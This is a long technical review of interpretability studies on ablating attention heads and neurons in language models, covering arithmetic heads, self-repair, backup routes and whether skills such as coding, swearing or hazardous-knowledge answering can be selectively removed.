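AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a technique from brain imaging to look for language neurons. According to Hanna and colleagues, AlKhamissi's team selected neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and zeroing those neurons harmed the model. Hanna and colleagues argue that this harm may have little to do with language. A few neurons in these models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so their activations are likely to differ greatly between any two sets of text. Zeroing them can disrupt the whole model, so this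 kind of ablation would be a poor test of whether arithmetic survives the loss of language.

Studies of people inspired much of this work. Kisako and colleagues cite Varley and colleagues (2005), whose patients had severe agrammatic aphasia, a loss of grammar, but could still do nested calculations. They also cite brain-imaging research by Amalric and Dehaene (2018), in which mathematical thinking engaged a network that barely included the classical language areas. However, Nakai and Okanoya (2018) found priming between the structures of sentences and arithmetic expressions, which suggests that language and arithmetic interact.

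The patients show that an adult brain can calculate without intact grammar. A language model may be organised differently, since it learns arithmetic from text by predicting tokens. But the patients had language damage that left calculation intact, and the arithmetic ablations provide no such case.

### Arithmetic may simply be fragile

Arithmetic might fail after an ablation just because it is easier to disrupt than language. Shrestha and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, without trying to target arithmetic. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and programming, but summarisation mostly survived unless the damage made the models' text degenerate in general.

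To test calculation separately from writing, researchers asked 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially reduced accuracy even on these questions. When they removed a quarter of the layers from models in three families, average accuracy fell to 29%. Further training restored only part of the lost accuracy.

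Some failures look highly selective. In one solution, a pruned model correctly works out that Gary has 32 chickens, each laying six eggs a day, but then calculates 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548. The story and the choice of operations are right, and only the calculations are wrong. A researcher who saw this after removing a few maths heads might take it as evidence that those heads are specific to arithmetic.

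The same fragility affects other tasks where small errors matter. Removing layer 23 from Qwen 2.5 7B greatly increased the number of mismatched brackets in its programs. One missing bracket often breaks a program, whereas a summary can still be usable with a poorly chosen word. Arithmetic may be fragile for the same reason, whether or not the model has components specific to it.

The location of the damage also matters a lot, which fragility alone doesn't explain. Some of the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B can be removed with little effect on these tasks, and zeroing five random heads caused no clear loss on bare sums. The middle layers contain the operand heads L15H13 and L16H21, so removing layer 15 or 16 may disable arithmetic by removing one of these heads, even though the researchers weren't targeting it.

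### Has anyone shown a double dissociation?

An ablation that lowers language scores and spares sums would rule out fragility as the whole explanation. Bair and colleagues' data contain some ablations like this, although they don't present them as a double dissociation. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Model and ablation | Bare sums | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, intact | 85.3 | 79.3 | 68.0 |
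| Five maths heads off | 25.1 | 78.5 | 67.5 |
| L0H31 off | 82.7 | 46.9 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, intact | 68.3 | 70.5 | 60.4 |
| Five maths heads off | 14.7 | 70.2 | 59.2 |
| L0H23 off | 63.0 | 32.9 | 60.1 |
| L0H14 off | 70.5 | 69.0 | 23.7 |

In the 8B model, removing the maths heads lowers the score on bare sums by 60 points and on HellaSwag by less than one. Removing L0H31 instead lowers the HellaSwag score by 32 points and the score on sums by less than three. Removing L0H23 has a similar effect in the 3B model. The maths heads' larger effect on sums therefore can't be explained simply by sums being easier to disrupt than HellaSwag. The result for L0H14 rules out the same explanation for the difference between sums and MMLU.

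It is less clear that L0H31 and L0H23 are language heads. Bair and colleagues class both as universal heads. Removing L0H31 also lowers the BoolQ score by 12 points and the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 68.3% to zero. The GSM8K score falls by only nine points, so the model can still write out a solution. HellaSwag compares long endings, and these heads may matter more for scoring long text than for understanding it. The table doesn't show that a model can still do arithmetic after losing its grasp of grammar.

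*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by comparing 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning (such as whether a surface reflects sunlight) and social reasoning (such as what emotion an event would cause).

For each task, they used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron mattered, and selected the top 0.1%. They then ran the model on a different task while replacing those neurons' activations with their values from a prompt that had a different answer. The average losses of accuracy were:

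| Neurons selected for | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation between language and formal reasoning. The intact models' average accuracy was between 81% and 85% for every kind of task, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the dissociation. Han and colleagues got similar results with zero and mean ablation. When they removed language neurons, the reasoning in the output was largely intact, but the sentences contained grammatical errors.

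The physical and social questions are also the best available evidence about verbal reasoning. They require the model to draw a conclusion from a description in words, and removing neurons for formal reasoning reduced performance on them only slightly. However, all 46 tasks measure only the next token, so, like the general benchmarks, they don't test long answers.

The main limitation for someone trying to disable only arithmetic is that "formal reasoning" combines arithmetic, logic and computer code. The 32% is an average over all of these, so it doesn't show how much logic suffers when the neurons are selected using only sums. Han and colleagues found that mathematical and coding tasks share substantially more neurons with each other than with other kinds of tasks. Ablating arithmetic neurons is therefore more likely to damage code, and perhaps logic, than grammar or reasoning about people.

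Han and colleagues' results also differ from those of Hanna and colleagues, who found little overlap between grammar tasks. Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 12.9% between tasks of the same kind and 3.0% between tasks of different kinds. They compared individual neurons in much larger models, whereas Hanna and colleagues compared connections between heads and whole MLP layers. Model size and the choice of components could each contribute to the difference in results. In GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, Han and colleagues found a division between language and the other tasks, but none between the three kinds of reasoning.

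Han and colleagues removed neurons, so their results don't show how removing the operand heads would affect verbal reasoning. A direct test would switch off L15H13 and L16H21 in Llama 3.1 8B and give the model logic puzzles that contain no numbers and require several written steps. If those heads only carry operands, the model should solve these puzzles about as well as before.

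## Backup routes to the answer after ablation

Llama 3.1 8B still gets some bare sums and GSM8K problems right without its five maths heads. Later components may compensate for the missing heads while the model is running, or the model may not need those heads for questions in a different form. In either case, the ablation blocks one route to the answer without removing the skill from the model.

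### Self-repair

When researchers ablate part of a model, later parts sometimes make up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's answer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised that logit much more than before. After ablations of middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits.

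Suppose that "8" has a logit of 14, of which an early head contributes 4 and a later head contributes 1. When a researcher removes the early head, the later head's contribution rises from 1 to 4. The logit loses 4 and gains 3, so the measured effect of the ablation is only 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's own contribution

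which here is −1 − (−4) = 3. With the same invented numbers, the four possible ablations are:

| Heads off | Early head contributes | Later head contributes | Logit of "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Early | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Later | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 9 |

If "7" has a logit of 11, the model still answers "8" with either head off alone, but answers "7" with both off. Testing the heads individually would suggest that neither matters much. Adding their separate effects would predict a loss of 2, but the actual loss is 5. The group search in Bair and colleagues assumes that effects are additive, so it could underestimate the importance of a head with a good backup.

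Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show how badly this can distort a ranking of heads. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Patching the heads that normally supply the name had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup heads. When they held some later components at their original values so that these couldn't compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Across five tasks, including two-digit addition, their search method ranked heads at least as well as patching each head individually.

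Self-repair is much less regular than in the example. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models in several families, using ordinary text, and found that repair was usually partial. The amount of repair for the same head varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

### Backups and released opposition

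Ablating a head can have a small effect even when nothing takes over its work. Suppose an early head adds 4 to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for head L30H8 made up for 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

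Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of existing opposition to the main signal. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false, weakening the main signal by degrees instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, whereas a component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion to it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at other strengths to within about 9% of its range. However, they selected components linked to words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions may not hold for other components, let alone for arithmetic.

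Some heads look like real backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one in GPT-2 small that adds 0.07 to the right name's lead in the intact model and 0.21 after the main heads are removed. Because this head was already helping slightly, the increase is hard to explain as the head ceasing to oppose the answer. Backup and reduced opposition can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads of Pythia-410M were switched off one at a time, the backup response grew while the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero.

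Part of self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from later heads or neurons. A model rescales its final vector to a standard size before comparing it with the stored vectors. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, though Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% in their task. Zero ablation can exaggerate the effect. In Pythia-160M, zeroing a head sometimes raised the logit of a token that the head had favoured.

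Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even without ablation. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happens more often at numbers and punctuation than at ordinary words such as "sustainability". The next layer may therefore partly cancel an arithmetic head's output in the intact model, and ablating the head may also remove some of that cancellation.

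It isn't clear how much of this applies to arithmetic heads, because most of the measurements concern components that push directly towards an answer. L15H13 and L16H21 mainly supply numbers to the MLP layers, so another head would have to supply the same numbers to repair their loss. The other heads in layer 15 can't respond to the loss of L15H13, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. A replacement would have to come from layer 16 or later, and by then the MLP layers have begun to work out the answer. This leaves little room for repair, which may be why ablating a few heads lowers accuracy on sums by 60 points.

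### Several sets of heads for one task

If different sets of heads can each support a skill, removing one set may leave the skill intact. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) looked for such sets by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They trained only the gates, to make the model assign a high probability to correct solutions.

A gate on a head that makes no difference could end up anywhere. Nam and colleagues therefore trained the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0:

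| Role of the head | Gate under pressure towards 1 | Gate under pressure towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

With G⁺ for the gate in the middle column and G⁻ for the gate in the last one, the scores are

helping = G⁻, interfering = 1 − G⁺, irrelevant = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

A head with gates of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.1 for helping, 0.1 for interfering and 0.81 for irrelevance. When the researchers switched off heads in order of these scores, performance changed as expected from the labels.

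Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times for each of four Llama models and three kinds of task. In Llama 3.1 8B, 25% of the heads helped with mathematics in every run, and 75% helped in at least one, so about half of the heads belonged to some working sets but not others. For questions about syntax, only 1.4% helped in every run and 68.5% in at least one. The researchers conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task and overlap little.

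Of the three tasks, mathematics relies on the least interchangeable heads, which should make it easier to disable. The heads to remove are those that appear in every working set, and L15H13 and L16H21 are natural candidates. But the mathematics data consisted of full written solutions, so many of the heads that help in every run may be needed for English, notation or the order of the steps. The 25% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many heads do calculations.

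### Removing heads can raise accuracy

Some heads make arithmetic worse. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched three models for up to three heads whose removal improves a task. They zeroed each head separately on 2,000 sums, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every pair and triple of those. They then tested the best set on 1,000 sums that had played no part in the search:

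| Model | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, selected heads off |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 70.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 89.5% | 90.9% |

With a test of this size, the gain for Qwen could be chance, but the gains for SmolLM3 and Llama are too large to be chance. Removing other small sets of heads raised scores on programming, HellaSwag and BoolQ by 1 to 5 points.

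Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they prove only for a very simple attention model. In their model, two tasks share an input. One task should ignore it, and the other should multiply it by 2. If training weights both tasks equally and penalises squared errors, the best compromise is to multiply the input by 1, which is wrong for both. Training tends to concentrate this compromise in one head. Removing that head eliminates the error on the first task and doubles it on the second. They don't claim that this happens in real language models.

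Results from Bair and colleagues show a similar trade-off. Removing head L0H14 from Llama 3.2 3B ruined its MMLU score but slightly raised its accuracy on bare sums, so a head can support one task and slightly hinder another.

A head's role can also change within a single task. In Nam and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, 21% of heads interfered with mathematics in at least one run, but only 1% did so in all ten. Whether a head interferes depends on which other heads are active. The label "arithmetic head" for L15H13 describes the effect of removing it from an otherwise intact model. Removing it could have a different effect once other heads are off.

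The SmolLM3 result also means that a model's accuracy can understate what its weights can do. No training took place, so SmolLM3 could already do many of the sums it was getting wrong. The same could be true of a model after an ablation. One way to check would be to switch off L15H13 and L16H21 in Llama 3.1 8B, then search for further heads whose removal raises accuracy again. If the search found any, the damaged model would have had a working route to the answer that those heads were obstructing.

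### Other ways to get the answer

Written working is the backup route with the most direct evidence. Removing the maths heads leaves Llama 3.1 8B with 48% of its correct GSM8K answers and 29% of its correct answers on bare sums. Writing out the steps therefore doesn't fully make up for the ablation, but the GSM8K loss is smaller than the damage to bare sums would predict. If the model had an independent 29% chance of still getting each calculation right, it would keep only about 2.5% of its correct answers on problems with three calculations.

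Calculations must therefore fail less often inside written solutions than on their own. The numbers in GSM8K may be smaller, and a model can recall small sums from memory. The scoring of bare sums may be stricter. Or the written steps may themselves help, by repeating the operands where other heads can attend to them or by splitting a hard calculation into easier ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have the ablated model solve the bare sums it got wrong again, this time digit by digit. This would also require the model to copy its intermediate results correctly, which may depend on different heads.

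Rewording a problem seems to help more when a model has lost heads than when it has lost neurons. Disrupting the shared neurons that Naganna and colleagues identified hurt performance in every format, whereas removing head L17H22 from Llama-7B damaged subtraction much more in one wording than in the others. Spelling out the numbers probably wouldn't help, because Kisako and colleagues' circuits for sums in digits and in words can largely replace each other, but that evidence comes from intact models.

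For some tasks, a model can use a separate route when the prompt contains worked examples. Nam and colleagues trained gates on Llama 3.2 3B to disable tasks prompted with ten examples while preserving tasks prompted with an instruction and one example. They also trained gates to do the reverse. They used six simple word tasks, such as giving an antonym, and always tested the gates on a task left out of training. For plurals, the gates that targeted instructions lowered accuracy from 98% to 0% with an instruction, but only from 98% to 92% with ten examples. The separation was not always this clear, since the gates that targeted examples also lowered accuracy with an instruction from 98% to 21%.

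An ablated model that fails a task when given only an instruction may still do it when the prompt includes worked examples. Examples are less likely to help with "46 + 38 =", because the plus sign already specifies the task, and examples with other numbers can't supply the 46 if the ablation has cut off the model's access to it. They might help more if the ablation had damaged heads that recognise the task or the form of the answer. A fair test would give the ablated and intact models the same sums, with no examples and with ten, and compare how much each model improves.

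With a calculator, the model only has to choose the operation and copy the right numbers into an expression such as 46 + 38, and a program returns 84. The edited model that wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 had done both, so a calculator would have corrected its answer. A calculator would not have fixed the incoherent solution from Christ and colleagues' pruned model. For the operand heads, the evidence is only indirect, but existing GSM8K solutions could provide a first estimate of how much a calculator would help. A script could recompute every expression that the ablated model wrote and count how many final answers this corrects. The estimate would be too low if removing the heads also caused copying errors that a model could avoid in a calculator's fixed format.

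Retraining can also bring a skill back, as it did for multiplication in Lee and colleagues' small model, though some of the recovered skill may be newly learned.

### Restoring the operands

If the ablated model reaches the correct answer by another route, that doesn't show whether the original calculation still works. A more direct test is to keep the question the same, restore the operands at the last position and check whether the model gives the correct sum again.

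Vaidyanathan and colleagues use two measures that make the logic clear. For an original prompt a, an altered prompt a′ and a set of heads M, they are

loss = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

recovery = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

where Y is the right answer's lead over a wrong one, and M(a) stands for the heads' outputs on prompt a. The loss measures how much the answer depends on the heads, and the recovery measures how much of the answer they can bring back. Ordinary ablations measure only a loss.

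Simply restoring a head's own output would undo the ablation and prove nothing. The operands should come from sums with different answers. For 46 + 38 in Llama 3.1 8B, the test could go as follows:

1. Zero all five maths heads and confirm that the model no longer answers 84.
2. Run "46 + 21 =" on the intact model and save the output of L16H21, which should carry the 46.
3. Run "12 + 38 =" on the intact model and save the output of L15H13, which should carry the 38.
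4. Run "46 + 38 =" with the five heads off, but insert the two saved outputs at the last position.

The two source sums have the answers 67 and 50. If the model now writes 84, the answer can't have come ready-made from either of them, so the later layers must have combined the numbers. Over many sums, the result would be

share recovered = (restored accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (intact accuracy − ablated accuracy)

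With 85% intact, 25% ablated and 79% restored, for example, the share is 0.9.

Two controls would make the result much more convincing. If step 3 uses "12 + 39 =" instead, the answer should change to 85 even though the prompt still contains 38. Inserting the heads' average outputs shouldn't restore the sum, because mean ablation does nearly as much damage as zeroing them.

If the sum didn't return, the inserted vectors might be unsuitable, for example because a head's output depends on both numbers. Repeating the replacement with the other three heads on would test this. If the model still answered 84, the vectors would be usable, and the failure would have to come from losing those three heads.

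A model will probably recover the correct sum after head ablation. Mamidanna and colleagues' cut-down model shows that the later layers can add three numbers when only five heads pass the numbers to them. Naganna and colleagues copied activations into sums the model had gotten wrong, but their results can't settle whether a model recovers on its own, because those activations already contained the answer.

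The test would be more informative for methods that change weights throughout the model, such as Christ and colleagues' pruning or the curvature edit, because these could have damaged the delivery of the operands, the calculation or both. Inserting the operand vectors from the intact model would show how much of the loss came from delivery. Du and colleagues' removal of 320 neurons would be a useful comparison. It leaves the operand heads in place, so the numbers still reach the last position and restoring them shouldn't bring addition back.

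## Whether other narrow skills can be removed the same way

Bair and colleagues used their search on three skills besides mathematics: writing short Python programs (MBPP), swearing and rhyming. The table gives the points each model lost without its top five heads, with standard deviations over three searches. Every intact model scores 100 on swearing.

| Model | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
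| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 ± 3.8 of 58.4 | 80.0 ± 6.0 | 18.3 ± 4.5 of 65.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.4 ± 5.9 of 46.2 | 36.0 ± 16.0 | 20.1 ± 16.3 of 67.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.9 ± 1.1 of 32.2 | 73.0 ± 25.0 | 32.7 ± 7.7 of 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36.0 ± 0.0 of 36.0 | 32.6 ± 30.2 | 30.1 ± 10.7 of 56.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.9 ± 4.1 of 37.6 | 61.2 ± 29.7 | 27.7 ± 10.3 of 38.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 49.0 ± 4.3 of 53.6 | 21.8 ± 7.2 | 17.4 ± 1.3 of 29.2 |

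The Llama models lose only about a fifth of their correct MBPP answers, compared with more than half on GSM8K. The Qwen models lose more than nine tenths. A more thorough, greedy search didn't find a much larger MBPP loss for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the five heads it found lowered the model's score by 20.0 points, from 58.4. For rhyming, removing the heads found by the same search lowered the score by 59.3 points, from 65.5, so the small rhyming loss in the table is mostly due to the less thorough search.

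The zero for Qwen 2.5 14B doesn't show that the model can no longer program. An MBPP answer fails if the model picks the wrong method, leaves out a colon or surrounds the program with text that the test can't process. With the universal head L1H29 off, Llama 3.1 8B also scores zero on MBPP, but it answers every question with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. The two larger Qwen models score well below the 3B one even when intact, so the test's format may already be lowering their scores.

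The results for the Qwen coding heads don't include a second coding benchmark, which would help show whether the loss extends beyond the first. For Llama, removing the heads found on MBPP lowered the score on a second benchmark, HumanEval, by about 16 points in the 8B model, but by only 4 of 51 points in the 3B model and 2 of 31 in the 1B model. Much of the loss in the two smaller models may therefore be specific to MBPP.

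Swearing seems the easiest skill to remove. In Llama 3.1 8B, head L11H2 comes first in all four searches, and removing it alone cuts the number of swear words by 82%. But the test only counts swear words in the answers to 12 prompts, such as a parent asking which words to keep a son from using. A model that refused to answer or wrote asterisks would score zero even if it could still produce the words, so removing L11H2 may make the model more polite without affecting its vocabulary. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing head L0H14 increased the number of swear words by 40%.

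The small number of prompts also helps explain the wide error bars. Each search used six of the 12 prompts, and the final test included those six. In one series of ablations on Llama 3.1 8B, the count was 4.7% of its original value with four heads ablated and 14.6% with five.

### Hazardous knowledge or multiple choice

WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, is closer to what people would want to remove from a model. Random guessing scores 25% on it. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues searched separately for five heads for each subject. In the smaller models, they found single heads that affected all three subjects. The accuracies before and after ablation, in per cent, were:

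| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, five heads off | Llama 3.2 3B, L0H14 off | Llama 3.2 1B, L0H22 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 72.5 → 72.0 | 64.5 → 23.4 | 56.5 → 26.0 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 53.2 → 50.0 | 45.1 → 24.8 | 43.6 → 26.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 45.9 → 43.3 | 40.7 → 25.6 | 36.4 → 22.4 |
| MMLU | – | 60.4 → 23.7 | 45.9 → 24.6 |
| ARC Challenge | – | 46.4 → 46.8 | 38.1 → 38.0 |

In the 8B model, none of the search methods found components whose removal caused a large loss. Removing the five biology heads lowered general benchmark scores by 1.0 point, twice as much as it lowered biology scores.

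In the smaller models, removing one head, L0H14, lowers accuracy on all three WMDP subjects to chance. MMLU also falls to chance but ARC Challenge doesn't, so Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles a format. Someone who tested only WMDP and grade-school mathematics would think the removal had worked very well, because GSM8K falls by just 1.3 points.

The way these tests are usually scored suggests a more specific explanation. MMLU and WMDP are normally scored on the letters A to D, whereas ARC Challenge is scored on the text of each option. Ablating a head that links an answer to its letter would produce this pattern. If L0H14 is such a head, the ablated model could still explain a hazardous procedure in response to an open question. Asking the WMDP questions without options would show whether it can.

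L0H14 is a good starting point for checking the 3B result, and L0H16 has nearly the same effect. The longer published list of WMDP heads for this model seems to be a copy of the 8B model's list, because it includes L31H14 and the 3B model has only 28 layers.

### Training away code

Changing the weights can lower coding scores much further than removing five heads did in Llama. Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, had Llama 3 8B write its own solutions to MBPP problems, collected 1,009 of them and trained a LoRA update on them. Adding such an update makes a model more likely to write this kind of code, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. They then trained an update on GSM8K to repair the model's mathematics, and subtracted a second code update:

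new weights = old weights − 4 × code update + maths update − 0.4 × second code update

| Stage | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 65.9% | 74.4% |
| First code update subtracted | 5.3% | 59.6% |
| Maths update added | 10.6% | 68.2% |
| Second code update subtracted | 0.3% | 65.1% |

The final GSM8K score doesn't measure how much mathematics survived the removal of code, because the model had extra training on GSM8K during the procedure. Subtracting the first code update lowered the GSM8K score by 15 points. In Mistral 7B, the same procedure reduced the MBPP score to zero but raised GSM8K from 37.6% to 44.1%. The maths training must have caused that increase. A fair comparison would give an intact model the same maths training.

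Xie and colleagues chose GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, because Li and colleagues had found neurons that respond to both code and numbers. Adding the maths update from those problems doubled the score on MBPP, a coding benchmark, which is further evidence of overlap between the two skills. Ablating an attention head provides similar evidence. Zeroing the universal head L0H27 in Qwen 2.5 14B lowers coding scores by 44.5 points on average and maths scores by 19.7, but general benchmark scores by only 1.9.

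However, Xie and colleagues report that the code and maths updates are nearly independent. They compared the eight main directions of each and found an average similarity of 0.04, on what they describe as a scale from 0 to 1. But by their formula, two identical sets of directions would score only 0.35, and two random sets in a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.016. The overlap is therefore small, but may be greater than chance.

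RMU, the method that pushes activations towards a random direction, did better in one respect, removing most of the coding score without a measured loss in mathematics. It lowered MBPP from 69.3% (the intact score in the main results) to 20.6% and left GSM8K at 74.6%. But this result isn't dependable, because in Mistral 7B RMU only lowered MBPP from 52.6% to 41.5%. The only coding tests for either method were MBPP and a version of it with more test cases, so the models may have lost a way of answering these prompts and kept much of their knowledge of programming.

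### What makes a skill removable

Three features seem to explain most of the differences between these skills: a dataset that isolates the skill, inputs that pass through few components, and the lack of a ready substitute. This explanation is based on a handful of cases, and nobody has tested its predictions.

Li and colleagues note that their methods can remove only what a dataset captures, and ablation has the same limit. Arithmetic suits ablation very well because every sum can be paired with a similar prompt that contains the same numbers but needs no calculation. An MBPP problem combines reading English, choosing a method and writing exact syntax, and it's hard to write a matching prompt that differs in only one of these. WMDP separates its subjects from other subjects better than it separates knowledge from the skill of answering multiple-choice questions by letter. It also tests only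 a few thousand facts out of many more, so a model could fail every question and still know an important fact that the test leaves out.

Prompts designed to isolate a behaviour can be unlike the model's ordinary use. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) studied how code models choose a programming language. Their main prompts forced the choice at a known position, and the measured preference for the prompt's language was about 1.6 out of a maximum of 2. On ordinary code in the same languages, it was about 0.01, because the model was rarely about to make that choice. Components found with the forced-choice prompts may have little to do with ordinary programming.

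Whether a skill can be removed this way probably depends mostly on how its inputs travel through the model. In Llama 3, most sums depend on the two operand heads. Rhyming may work similarly, since a rhyme has to match one particular word in the prompt. Head L0H29 ranks first in all four searches for rhyming in Llama 3.1 8B.

A program has no such single input. One token may depend on a variable name ten lines earlier, another on an open bracket, and another on the wording of the request. Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of programming language doesn't depend on a few heads either. They ranked heads and MLP layers by the effect of ablating them, extracted a circuit from the top candidates, and compared it with random sets of the same size. The circuit beat the random sets in one of 15 combinations of model and language with 12 candidates, and in six with 40. The circuits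 consisted mostly of MLP layers and differed from model to model. Choosing between Python and Rust is a different task from programming, so this is only weak evidence about code in general.

Hazardous knowledge has the structure least suited to this kind of removal. It consists of many separate facts, and any component that handles all of them likely handles harmless facts too. Removing such a component would make ordinary knowledge fail along with the hazardous kind, similar to the L0H14 result.

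It is harder to judge whether a model has other ways to perform a removed skill, because few of these experiments looked for them. In arithmetic, self-repair can do little to restore a missing operand, but a model can still recall small sums or work in written steps. Llama 3.1 8B solves 38% of MBPP problems with the best five coding heads off, so it has other ways of writing those programs, either because the work was always spread across more components or because other heads took over. Ordinary knowledge can also substitute for hazardous knowledge, since a model that has lost one fact about a pathogen may be able to infer it from general microbiology.

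A new skill with all three features could test the argument. A Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, has unlimited examples, one exact answer and a small input for each step. If five heads mattered no more for the cipher than for MBPP, the route of the inputs would explain less than it seems to.

### Easy to find and costly to lose

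Adding two numbers is a narrow procedure, but many tasks use it. Without its arithmetic heads, Llama 3.1 8B fails half of the word problems it used to solve, and ablating the calendar neurons would also impair its handling of dates.

Any ablation that removes addition will also make the model fail word problems that contain a sum, unless a calculator does the sum. This is not a fault of the method. If verb agreement failed too, that would be a fault, because either the heads or neurons it relies on were also used for arithmetic or the ablation damaged the model generally. A more precise ablation could spare verb agreement.

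The first kind of loss has little effect on general benchmark scores because few of the questions require addition. Suppose that 10% of the questions people ask a model involve addition, and the ablation turns 70% of those answers from right to wrong. That is 7% of all answers, even if the model's average over HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU falls by only one point.

By contrast, very few people need hazardous knowledge, such as how to enhance a pathogen, so most users would lose nothing if it were removed. But it's hard to remove because it is so similar to ordinary biology. How rarely people use a skill is therefore a poor guide to how easily researchers can find it in a model. Swearing is the only skill here that looks both easy to find and easy to do without, and the evidence for this comes from 12 prompts.

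A second experiment by Xie and colleagues shows how close neighbours complicate the removal of a very narrow skill. They tried to stop Llama 3 8B from picking out the names of people in a text, while it continued to pick out organisations, concepts, locations and dates. They measured each ability with an F1 score, which combines how many names the model finds with how many of its answers are right:

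| Stage | People | Organisations | Concepts | Locations | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| First update for people subtracted | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| First update for the other four added | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| After three rounds | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The first subtraction wasn't selective, since the score for concepts fell by a slightly larger share than the score for people. Training on the other four types then restored most of the score for people, although it wasn't meant to teach the model to find them. The selective result in the last row took two more rounds of subtracting and retraining. Arithmetic also has related skills, such as counting on and comparing numbers, and further training on those might restore some addition.

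### Modules or necessary parts

Bair and colleagues conclude that language models are modular, with different skills depending on different small sets of heads. Their best argument is that the search selects heads only for their effect on the target task, yet most of the heads it finds can be removed without harming other abilities. They also compare these heads to the experts in mixture-of-experts models, whose designers build in specialised parts and send each input to only a few of them.

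Some of this specificity is to be expected, however, because most heads matter little for the general benchmarks. Apart from the universal heads, heads with a large effect on sums will usually have a small effect on HellaSwag.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) provides independent support for modularity. Wang used only the weights to calculate how closely the directions that one component writes to the residual stream match those that another reads, then grouped strongly connected heads into communities. Ablating one community removed 94.7% of the model's ability to continue a repeated passage by copying. Because Wang identified the groups without using any task, they are better candidates for modules than five heads picked for their effect on a benchmark.

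But this community covers more than one skill. It contains all five heads known for that kind of copying and two of the three known for supplying the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Wang also found that deleting just two dimensions of the residual stream removed 82% to 96% of the copying ability in six models. The copying therefore depends on a channel that many components share, and removing that channel is different from removing a set of heads.

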